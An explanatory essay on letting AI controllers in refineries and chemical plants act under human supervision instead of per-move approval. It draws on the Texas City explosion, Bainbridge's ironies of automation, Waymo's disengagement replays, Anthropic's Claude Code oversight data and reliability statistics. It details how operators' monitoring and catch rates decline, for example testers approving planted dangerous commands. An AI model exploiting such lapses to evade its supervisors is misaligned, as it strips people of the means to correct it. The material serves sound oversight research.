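# When operators can safely intervene less: the evidence on moving industrial control from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop

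## What changes when an operator stops approving and starts supervising

In human-in-the-loop control of an industrial plant, a control action takes effect only after a person approves it or carries it out. In human-on-the-loop control, an automatic controller acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or correct it. Refineries, chemical works and power stations have long run their simplest control tasks with a human on the loop. For example, nobody approves each small valve movement that keeps a tank at a steady level. The newer proposal is to let AI controllers make the choices that operators still make themselves, such as how hard to fire a furnace or how much product to draw off. Here, an AI controller is software that has learned from plant data how to choose such settings.

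*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a person used to do the work. By that definition, an ordinary refinery already has several layers of automation, and an AI controller adds another.

### The layers around one distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Light components rise as vapour and leave at the top, while heavy ones run down and leave at the bottom. In March 2005, a column called the raffinate splitter overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery, and the explosion killed 15 people. It is a useful example because federal investigators described nearly every instrument on it. The tower was 170 feet tall and held 70 trays, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US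 Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Feed entered near the middle, and a furnace reheated liquid from the bottom and returned it to the tower.

The lowest layer of control is a sensor, which on this column was a level transmitter that measured the depth of liquid, but only over a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The operator picks a setpoint, the value the process should hold, such as 50 percent of the transmitter's span. The distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary computer control system, compares the reading with the setpoint and opens or closes a valve on the line that carries heavy product to storage.

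The next layers are protections. An alarm alerts a person but does not act on the process. The splitter had two high-level alarms, one programmed to sound when the transmitter read 72 percent and one triggered by a separate hardwired switch at 7.9 feet. An interlock automatically stops or blocks equipment at a fixed limit, whatever the controller or operator does. The splitter had no interlock, though one might have cut the feed. The last layer was three relief valves, which opened automatically at 40, 41 and 42 pounds per square inch and discharged to a drum with an open stack.

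An AI controller usually sits between the operator and the DCS. It reads the same sensors and computes new setpoints, and the DCS moves the valves. It should have no control over interlocks or relief valves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner bodies. Its examples of AI at this level are mostly modest, such as spotting early signs of equipment trouble, predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions. For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies advise owners to limit its use without a human in the loop and to keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual control. They worry that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

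Layers of protection make a plant safer only to the extent that they fail independently. On the day of the accident, the crew pumped liquid into the splitter for over three hours while none came out. The transmitter reading drifted down from 97 to 78 percent as the true depth climbed to 158 feet, and the hardwired switch never sounded. An AI controller fed by that transmitter would have received the same false reading. To catch the error, a person or a system had to compare the flow into the splitter with the flow out, and CSB found that the control-room display did not show that imbalance adequately.

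### Who must act for a move to happen

The practical difference between the two arrangements is what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the controller computes that the furnace should fire two percent less. In advisory mode, it displays the recommendation, and the furnace doesn't change until the operator enters the new value. In closed-loop operation, the controller writes the value to the DCS and the furnace changes. If the operator isn't paying attention, the furnace stays on its old settings in advisory mode, which may or may not be safe, while in closed-loop operation the controller's mistakes take effect.

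Plants can also choose arrangements in between.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every move | The old setting stays | Approval becomes a reflex |
| Approval of large moves only | Small moves happen, large ones wait | Many small moves add up to a large one |
| Veto within a time limit | The move happens when time runs out | The limit is shorter than the time needed to understand the move |
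| Closed loop, one unit | The move happens at once | The operator notices late |
| Closed loop, several units per supervisor | Moves happen on all units | Two units need help together |

A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows why plants want to move down this table. A controller that revises one setpoint every five minutes makes 144 moves in a twelve-hour shift. If each approval takes half a minute, the operator spends 72 minutes approving them. If only one move in twenty is large enough to need approval, the operator judges about seven. A supervisor of six such controllers would face 864 moves in a shift and could not review each one carefully.

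After an operator stops approving each action, review can continue on a slower cycle. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone can halt or override a single output, from systemic oversight, where engineers look at performance over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can prevent future errors but is too slow to correct one in progress, such as a column that is overfilling.

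### Stages and levels of automation

"More automated" is too loose a phrase for comparing these arrangements. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages, any of which a machine can do to a greater or lesser extent. On the column they look like this:

- **Information acquisition:** instruments collect levels, flows and temperatures, and software filters them and puts them on a display.
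- **Information analysis:** software compares feed in with product out and estimates how fast the tower is filling.
- **Decision selection:** software proposes opening the bottom valve to 40 percent, or chooses that over cutting the feed.
- **Action implementation:** the DCS moves the valve.

A plant in advisory mode can heavily automate analysis and decisions while leaving action to a person. Moving to human-on-the-loop control may then change only the action stage, with the same model computing the same setpoints. The change looks small to an engineer, but it removes the only step that required the operator to look at each move.

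The levels date back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Later authors usually describe the ten levels as follows. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 it acts on its own. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only if its program selects the event for reporting at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out altogether. The boundary between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control falls between levels 5 and 6.

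This kind of ranking, which human-factors researchers call the degree of automation, describes how much the machine does. Researchers dispute whether it also predicts how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what people observe in real plants. It seems safest to use the ranking to describe an arrangement and to look elsewhere for evidence of the arrangement's effects.

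### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), written by a psychologist about process plants, makes the classic case against assuming that a supervisor will cope. It begins with how designers divide the work. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can specify and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary mix, weighted towards abnormal conditions. The operators' job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

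Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new value with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a novice. They then cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Something is probably already wrong when an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than average.

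Diagnostic skill also depends on practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had learned through manual control and that later generations would never acquire.

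Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. "Ironies of Automation" reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this and has to decide on minimal information.

Her strongest claims are about monitoring. Drawing on laboratory vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to detect problems, which raises the question of who will notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators write a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If the splitter's furnace slowly fouls,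 the controller fires it harder to keep the temperature on target. The operator discovers the problem only when the burners reach their limit, after it has been growing for weeks.

A supervisor also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant installed it to weigh more variables, faster, than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task when writing about computers that follow fully specified rules. As Xu (2026) points out in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, AI systems give probabilistic outputs and their behaviour may change with learning, so a supervisor often lacks even a rule to check against.

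Her paper bases its argument on small studies and observation, and it does not measure accident rates. Its conclusions are also more conditional than its reputation suggests. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended automatic shutdown, which removes most of the problem. Where failures develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response with no reliance on people. The difficulties she described are most serious in processes that somebody must stabilise over minutes. For those she proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which is the opposite of what a plant assumes when it counts savings on training among the benefits of its AI controller.

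Later researchers named the states of mind involved. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. On the splitter, that meant knowing that feed was entering and nothing was leaving, that the level must therefore be rising whatever the transmitter showed, and that the tower would overflow. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure risk warrants, so that failures are missed or noticed late. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. One entry in CSB's timeline resembles this. As pressure spiked, the board operator noticed that the drum alarm had not sounded and went back to treating the problem as trapped gas. Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust and reliance match what the automation can do in current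 conditions. Too little trust is also a calibration failure. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

### The question of total risk

Operators cause accidents too, so none of this proves that a person should approve every move. An operator closed the splitter's level valve, contrary to the start-up procedure. If the ordinary level loop had been in automatic with a setpoint near 50 percent, it would have opened the valve at every one of those false readings, because they were all far above 50. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, counting the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those that the AI creates.

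The question for a plant is whether total risk, including the risk that operators themselves cause, stays the same or falls when they intervene less. An intervention is any operator act that changes, blocks or replaces what the controller would have done. In simplified form:

*total risk = F × (1 − p) × C + H × K*

F is how often controller errors and plant faults create a hazard that only the operator can stop. The operator notices and corrects such a hazard in time with probability p, and C is the average harm when the operator doesn't. H is how often operators create a hazard that nothing else stops, and K is the average harm from such a hazard.

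Less intervention should reduce H, since people who touch the controls less make fewer wrong moves. If Bainbridge is right, it also reduces p. In an invented example, with figures per 10,000 operating hours and equal harm from every event, F is 2, p is 0.9 and H is 0.5, which gives 0.7 harmful events. If the change lowers H to 0.1 and p to 0.7, the total is still 0.7. If p fell only to 0.8, the total would be 0.5, and if it fell to 0.6, the total would be 0.9. Whether the change reduces harm therefore depends on how far p falls, and p is the hardest of these quantities to observe in a plant where failures are rare. F may also change, because an AI controller can run the process more steadily than people do but can also fail in ways they would not.

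A falling intervention rate does not by itself show that operators can safely intervene less. Operators may be stepping in less because the controller needs less correction or because they have stopped watching it, and the records of a shift with few interventions look the same in either case. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described supervisors as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

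The baseline also matters, because an exhausted crew on a poorly protected column is easy for a controller to beat. The CSB warned against blaming the Texas City crew alone. They were probably fatigued from working twelve-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days, they lacked the extra board operator that a staffing assessment had recommended, and they had no simulator on which to practise start-ups. Even without AI, better staffing would have lowered H and raised p, and a high-level interlock would have lowered F.

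The answer can also change from day to day for the same column. In 1996 Amoco, the refinery's earlier owner, analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-up than in normal running. Months of steady operation with few interventions are therefore weak evidence that an operator can safely stop approving moves during a restart.

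## Measuring what operators' interventions achieve now

Before a plant asks operators to intervene less, it should find out what their interventions do now. A log of interventions can give rough estimates of p, the chance that an operator catches a hazard in time, and H, how often operators create a hazard, if someone reviews the entries and checks some of the moves operators let through.

### What to record

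Control engineers had a workable list of operator interventions long before AI controllers. The list in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a Honeywell paper by Desborough and Miller from the early 2000s, includes changing a controller's setpoint, switching it from automatic to manual, moving the valve directly, and changing the limits or cost figures that an optimising controller uses. Operators make hundreds of these changes in a shift, and the control system's event log records most of them.

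An event log records what the operator did, but usually not what the controller would have done instead. A plant with an AI controller should store the controller's recommended value, the value the operator chose, the sensor readings, the software version and a short reason from the operator. It should also record whether the operator or the controller initiated the handover, because an operator who takes over when the controller hands back control after a sensor failure hasn't caught an error.

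Intervention rates are also easier to compare when they are counted per loop or per controller decision rather than per operator. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress*, a supplier's account of work at a customer's plant, reports about 65 switches between automatic and manual per operator per day in 2013, against an average of about 40 at comparable plants. An operator with the same habits but twice as many loops would score higher on that measure.

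### How often operators override ordinary controllers

Most automatic loops in a plant use a standard formula, called a PID controller, to hold a reading at its setpoint. In 1993 David Ender, who ran a controls company, wrote that more than 30 percent of the PID controllers at a typical plant ran in manual. Desborough and Miller later examined 26,000 PID controllers across several industries and classed 36 percent as open loop, meaning they were not really controlling anything. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) reports that, across 116 plants, 14 percent of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode and another 5 percent were occasionally outside it.

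There may well have been a steady decline, but these figures aren't directly comparable. Ender was reporting his impressions from projects. Desborough and Miller counted a loop as open if it was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30 percent of the data, while Nash counted time outside whatever mode the plant had designated as normal. Nash also runs a company that sells loop-monitoring software, and his data came from its customers, who presumably care more than most about their loops.

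Operators choose manual for various reasons. Some loops belong there, such as a bypass used only at start-up. Others are obsolete, or something in the process prevents the operator from switching them to automatic. According to Nash, operators tend to take over critical or dangerous loops that are running near a limit, or when the production rate changes a lot and nobody has adjusted the controller to match. Many have told him they feel safer in control. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) advises engineers looking for faulty loops to start with those in permanent manual, because operators quickly lose patience with a controller that works badly.

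Model predictive control (MPC) is the older technology most similar to an AI controller. It uses a model of the process to predict how several variables will respond, and it usually adjusts the setpoints of the PID loops beneath it. Desborough and Miller reported that as many as 30 percent of MPC controllers were inoperative. Operators had neutralised a similar number by narrowing the limits until the controller could change almost nothing. A plant that counted only switches to manual would have recorded those controllers as running without intervention.

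The figure is more than twenty years old, but accounts of newer systems describe the same decline. According to the trade magazine Process Industry Informer, an advanced control system typically delivers great value at first and then gradually less, until the plant shuts it off. The magazine attributes this to operators' distrust and, more seriously, to faults in the underlying loops and measurements. McMillan (2024), in *Ask the Automation Pros*, recalls a similar outcome with expert systems, an earlier form of AI that applies hand-written rules. The process companies he worked for spent many millions of dollars on them in the 1980s and 1990s, but they raised so many false alarms that operators asked for the announcements to be turned off, and the systems fell into disuse.

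These surveys show that operators override controllers a great deal, but not whether the overrides help. Nash cites a 2001 British government report estimating that poor loop control causes 5 to 15 percent excess energy use, as well as lost throughput and yield. An operator who switches a loop to manual near a limit may be using some of that extra energy to avoid a shutdown, which could be worthwhile or just a habit.

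### Sorting interventions by their effect

To measure what interventions achieve, a reviewer has to classify each past intervention into one of three groups: it prevented an upset, it made no difference, or it made things worse. An upset means the process leaves its normal limits and, as a result, spoils product, trips equipment or triggers a protection system.

An operator's stated reason for intervening doesn't show whether the intervention was needed. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) categorizes what caused self-driving cars in California to leave automated mode. These causes help engineers decide what to fix, but a driver can have a good reason to take over even when the car would have handled the situation.

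Operators often intervene for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million interruptions of Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. In another 7 percent, they already had enough help to continue on their own. An AI model classified the interruptions, so the percentages are approximate. Operators also override a controller because they have information it lacks, such as that a maintenance crew is about to isolate a pump. A log should separate these overrides from corrections of bad decisions.

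Harmful interventions are easy to miss because the damage often appears later, on another operator's shift. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case. A night operator retunes a controller for maximum production. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change, is trying to save energy. Alarms keep coming in, so he puts the controller in manual and then has to make repeated adjustments, which distract him from his other work. The event log contains a string of interventions by the day operator, each reasonable when he made it, and a reviewer who judged each entry separately would miss that a single change the night before caused them all.

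Simulator studies also show operators making mistakes. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with failing instruments and valves. One group had an AI system that suggested what to do. Many in that group preferred the on-screen written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and gave up on the AI. Across the experiment, participants who couldn't tell whether their actions were working sometimes switched to other procedures, including wrong ones. One person hit the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The participants were novices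 with an hour's training. The paper doesn't compare each departure from the AI's advice with what the advice would have achieved, so it doesn't establish how often participants were right to ignore the AI.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

A reviewer can see what happened after an intervention, but has to estimate what would have happened without it. The self-driving car company Waymo has published an unusually full account of how to do this. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each disengagement, meaning any time the car left automated mode, they did the following:

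1. They loaded the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the operator took over.
2. They ran the driving software forward for a few seconds, as if nobody had touched the controls.
3. They checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
4. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded path with a model of how a human would have reacted, and checked again.

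The fourth step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. A simple replay without the takeover would have the car slow down while the driver behind carried on at full speed, and it would show a crash that almost any driver would have avoided.

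In simulated replays, more than 99.9 percent of Waymo's disengagements led to no contact. The replays produced a contact in 29 cases, so the operators probably prevented about one for every 210,000 miles. If those 29 were less than 0.1 percent of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, nearly all of which made no difference to whether the car hit anything. How often the operators stepped in was therefore a very poor measure of what they achieved.

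Schwall and colleagues, who work for Waymo, state several limits of the method. The human models were Waymo's own and gave one fixed reaction to each situation, whereas a slightly slower driver might have crashed. The researchers ran the software version that was in the car at the time, because engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, and testing those versions on the same disengagements would have overstated their performance.

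A plant can do the same with a process simulator. It loads the readings from the moment of the intervention, lets the AI controller's move take effect and sees where the process goes. But a distillation column responds over hours, so small errors in the simulator have time to grow, and the reviewer must also decide what the operator would have done an hour later. To help with this, the plant can run each replay many times with slightly different assumptions about the feed and the equipment. If 30 of 100 runs end in an upset, the intervention counts as 0.3 of an upset prevented.

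Simulators also cost money to build. Desborough and Miller estimated that modelling how one variable responds to another cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering, and said that such models existed for far less than 1 percent of the processes under ordinary loop control. Plants that already run MPC or have a training simulator have less to build.

Shadow running is cheaper than simulation. The AI controller computes moves from live data but doesn't send them to the plant, and engineers compare its choices with the operators'. This is a good way to find disagreements but a poor way to judge a sequence of moves, because the live data reflect the operators' moves, not the controller's. If the controller would have cut the furnace at two o'clock and the operator didn't, then by three o'clock it is responding to a hotter column than it would have produced. Engineers can use shadow running to pick out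 the cases worth replaying, then use the simulator to estimate how they would have ended.

Someone also has to check the simulator against the real equipment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests on a closed course to confirm that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one. Waymo concluded that neither simulation nor driving alone gave enough information to judge readiness confidently. An equivalent test for a column would be to make a small, planned change in furnace firing and see whether the simulator predicts the response.

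### A worked intervention log

Suppose a plant runs an AI controller in advisory mode for six months. The AI makes a recommendation every 15 minutes, 17,520 in all, and the operators reject 350 of them. The intervention rate is 2 percent, or about one rejection every 12.5 hours. Engineers replay all 350 rejected recommendations and sort them.

| Result of the rejection | Number | Share of rejections |
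|---|---|---|
| Prevented an upset | 35 | 10% |
| Made no difference | 245 | 70% |
| Made things worse | 70 | 20% |

Operators' rejections made things worse 70 times and prevented an upset 35 times. The plant may still be better off with the operators, because an upset may cost much more than a poor choice. If a poor choice wastes a little steam and an upset stops production for a day, the 35 good rejections save far more than the 70 bad ones lose. The operators do more harm than good only if the average upset costs less than twice as much as the average poor choice.

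The table also leaves out the bad recommendations that operators accepted. A recommendation is bad if it would cause an upset unless someone corrected it. Operators accepted 17,170 recommendations, too many to review, so the engineers checked a random 1,000 and found 2 bad ones. At that rate, operators accepted about 34 bad recommendations in total. They caught another 35, or roughly half of the approximately 69 that the AI made. This catch rate estimates p for one kind of hazard, the controller's own mistakes, while operators still approve every move.

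This estimate is very rough because it depends on just two events. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2 in 1,000 runs from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent, so the operators could have missed between 4 and 124 bad recommendations, and their catch rate could be anywhere from 22 to 90 percent. If they catch 90 percent, they are an excellent safeguard that the plant would be foolish to weaken. If they catch only 22 percent, the plant already relies on the AI's judgement most of the time, and removing the approval step would change less than people expect.

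Checking more recommendations narrows the range. If the engineers reviewed 5,000 accepted recommendations and found 10 bad ones, the estimate would still be about half, but the interval would run from roughly 36 to 68 percent. They could also check more heavily where mistakes are most likely, such as on large moves or just before an alarm, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

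### Why a falling intervention rate proves little

Now suppose that operators reject only 175 recommendations in the next six months. The table gives three possible explanations, including the one the plant manager would prefer, that the controller has improved. All three assume that rejections fall by half in each group.

| | Bad recommendations | Caught | Missed | Bad ones per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
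| First six months | 69 | 35 | 34 | 2 |
| The controller has improved | 35 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Operators check half as much | 69 | 18 | 51 | 3 |
| Conditions were easier | 35 | 18 | 17 | 1, until conditions get harder |

If operators are checking less, the number of errors they miss has risen by half, but only a review of accepted recommendations would show this. Even then, a sample of 1,000 accepted recommendations would include about one bad one if the controller had improved and about three if operators were checking less, so a result of two would fit either explanation. With a sample of 5,000, the expected numbers are 5 and 15, which are much easier to tell apart.

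That check can't show whether the controller improved or the six months were easier. To find out, the plant has to compare similar periods, such as start-ups with other start-ups and feed changes with other feed changes. Some records don't include any difficult periods. Desborough and Miller note that plants don't usually run MPC during start-up or shutdown, so a low override rate for MPC reflects how it performs in the conditions that suit it best.

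From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a test driver took over because the technology had failed or safety required it. People used these public reports to rank companies. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, called such comparisons "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives they created. He pointed out that a company that wanted a good score could drive a lot of easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing somewhere else.

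The definition also left room for judgement, because it covered takeovers that safety required and somebody had to decide which ones those were. Schwall and colleagues, by contrast, counted every exit from automated mode. In February 2026 the state regulator, the California DMV, said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

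Two months later the state dropped them. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, including cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, system failures that make a test driver take over, and hard braking during testing. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Most of these events don't depend on how nervous the driver is. A plant could similarly track how often the process crosses fixed limits or trips an interlock, alongside its count of interventions.

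### From approving to interrupting: users of AI agents

The best recent data on people moving from approval to supervision come from programming. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off and interrupt when they saw something wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops) among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones.

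So by this measure, the users who had stopped approving each action intervened more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring actively, which is plausible. But a user who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, so some of the increase is interruptions replacing refusals. The figures also don't show how many errors the users missed.

Anthropic has better evidence about its own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is therefore more likely due to a better agent than to inattentive users. Users' skill may also reduce the need to step in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that an expert's instruction led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a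 novice's, and that experts' sessions succeeded about twice as often. However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and it may have rated some people as more expert because they wrote clear instructions.

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many people notice. Anthropic did this before it made automatic checking the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and that the company replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

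Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. A refinery operator running a real furnace would probably do better than 13.6 percent. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes were the same throughout. It also fits Anthropic's records of ordinary use, in which people approve 97 percent of requests to run a command. They seem to review larger decisions more carefully, since they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. A plant might therefore get more useful review by asking operators to approve the controller's targets for the shift rather than a setpoint every 15 minutes.

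Planted errors would also give a more precise catch rate than the worked example, where two bad recommendations in a sample of 1,000 left the rate almost unknown. If operators in a training simulator saw 100 bad recommendations scattered among thousands of ordinary ones and caught 50, the 95 percent interval would run from about 40 to 60 percent. The plant should spread the test over many operators and full-length shifts, because a short session would not show the kind of decline Anthropic found. Operators who know they are in a simulator may also be more alert than they are at four in the morning on a real shift, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

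## How much running time shows that a controller is reliable

The catch rate p measures how well operators back up a controller. A plant that plans to rely on them less also needs to estimate F, which includes how often the controller itself creates a hazard. Suppliers usually offer a long trouble-free run as evidence, and a short calculation gives the most that such a run can prove.

### The rule of three

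Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate that the run can't rule out is therefore

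*λ = 3/n*

If a controller runs for n hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its hourly failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If it fails once during those hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The best-known running record for an AI controller comes from a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan. The controller uses reinforcement learning and was trained by trial and error on a simulator. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, reports that the controller ran for 35 days (840 hours) in early 2022 without a manual takeover or off-specification product. It says the controller has since been in routine use for more than four years without what the company calls model-related problems.

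By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one per 280 hours, or about one every twelve days. Four years is about 35,000 hours, minus shutdowns, which lowers the limit to one per 11,700 hours, or about one every 16 months. The controller's actual failure rate may be far below either limit. The two records also count different events, since an operator could take over for a reason the company wouldn't classify as a model-related problem.

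Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After four years without failure, the chance of four more is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of another six months is about 89 percent.

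### What a plant may claim for an ordinary control system

The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, told plants not to assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in about 11 years (IEC, 2003). Dangerous failures are those that force a protection layer, such as an interlock, to act. *Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same figure and says a plant that needs to claim a lower rate must treat the control system as safety-related, which brings stricter requirements. The consultancy Kenexis calls the IEC clause probably the most disputed sentence in the standard. An AI controller that writes setpoints to the DCS would normally come under the same limit.

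The limit caps the reliability a plant may assume, but it doesn't show that any particular controller is that reliable. To show that from failure-free running alone, a plant would need 3/10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The four-year ENEOS record is consistent with a rate between eight and nine times the limit, and the 840-hour record with one about 360 times the limit. Even if most controller failures are harmless, a record with no failures of any kind gives the same upper bound for dangerous failures as for all failures.

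Such a test would also reject many good controllers. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour would have a 5 percent chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure. Even one with a tenth of that failure rate would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

### Two arguments about the limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) makes the classic case that testing can't establish very high reliability. It considers software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the software just met that limit, a tester would expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

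Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs and then project the trend forward. They explain that this process has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, increasing the total running time nearly twelvefold made the average time between failures less than four times longer.

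Despite both arguments, a plant may still be able to show that its controller is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli classed failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as moderate reliability, and the limit for ordinary control falls in the middle of that range. Thirty-four years is too long to spend collecting evidence from one column, but a plant could shorten that time by using other evidence.

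### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian statistics combines a prior belief with new data. Its weak point is the prior, because an assessor has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate and can rarely defend most of those numbers. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

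*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

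The same formula works for a plant. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the controller meets an engineering goal of ε failures per hour, and let p be the rate the plant wants to claim (not the catch rate). After n clean hours, the lowest confidence in the claim that fits these beliefs is

*θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]*

In the worst case, the controller either only just meets its goal or is only just worse than the claim. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by running the controller. The table uses a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a goal 100 times stricter, and a required confidence of 95 percent.

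| Prior confidence that the controller meets the goal | Clean hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 | 59 |
| 50% | 297,000 | 34 |
| 90% | 75,000 | 8.6 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95 percent confident that a controller is reliable needs no running time to reach that level. If the assessor starts at 90 percent, four years without a failure raise confidence only to about 93 percent. The argument for reliability therefore depends mostly on the assessor's reasons for starting at 90 percent.

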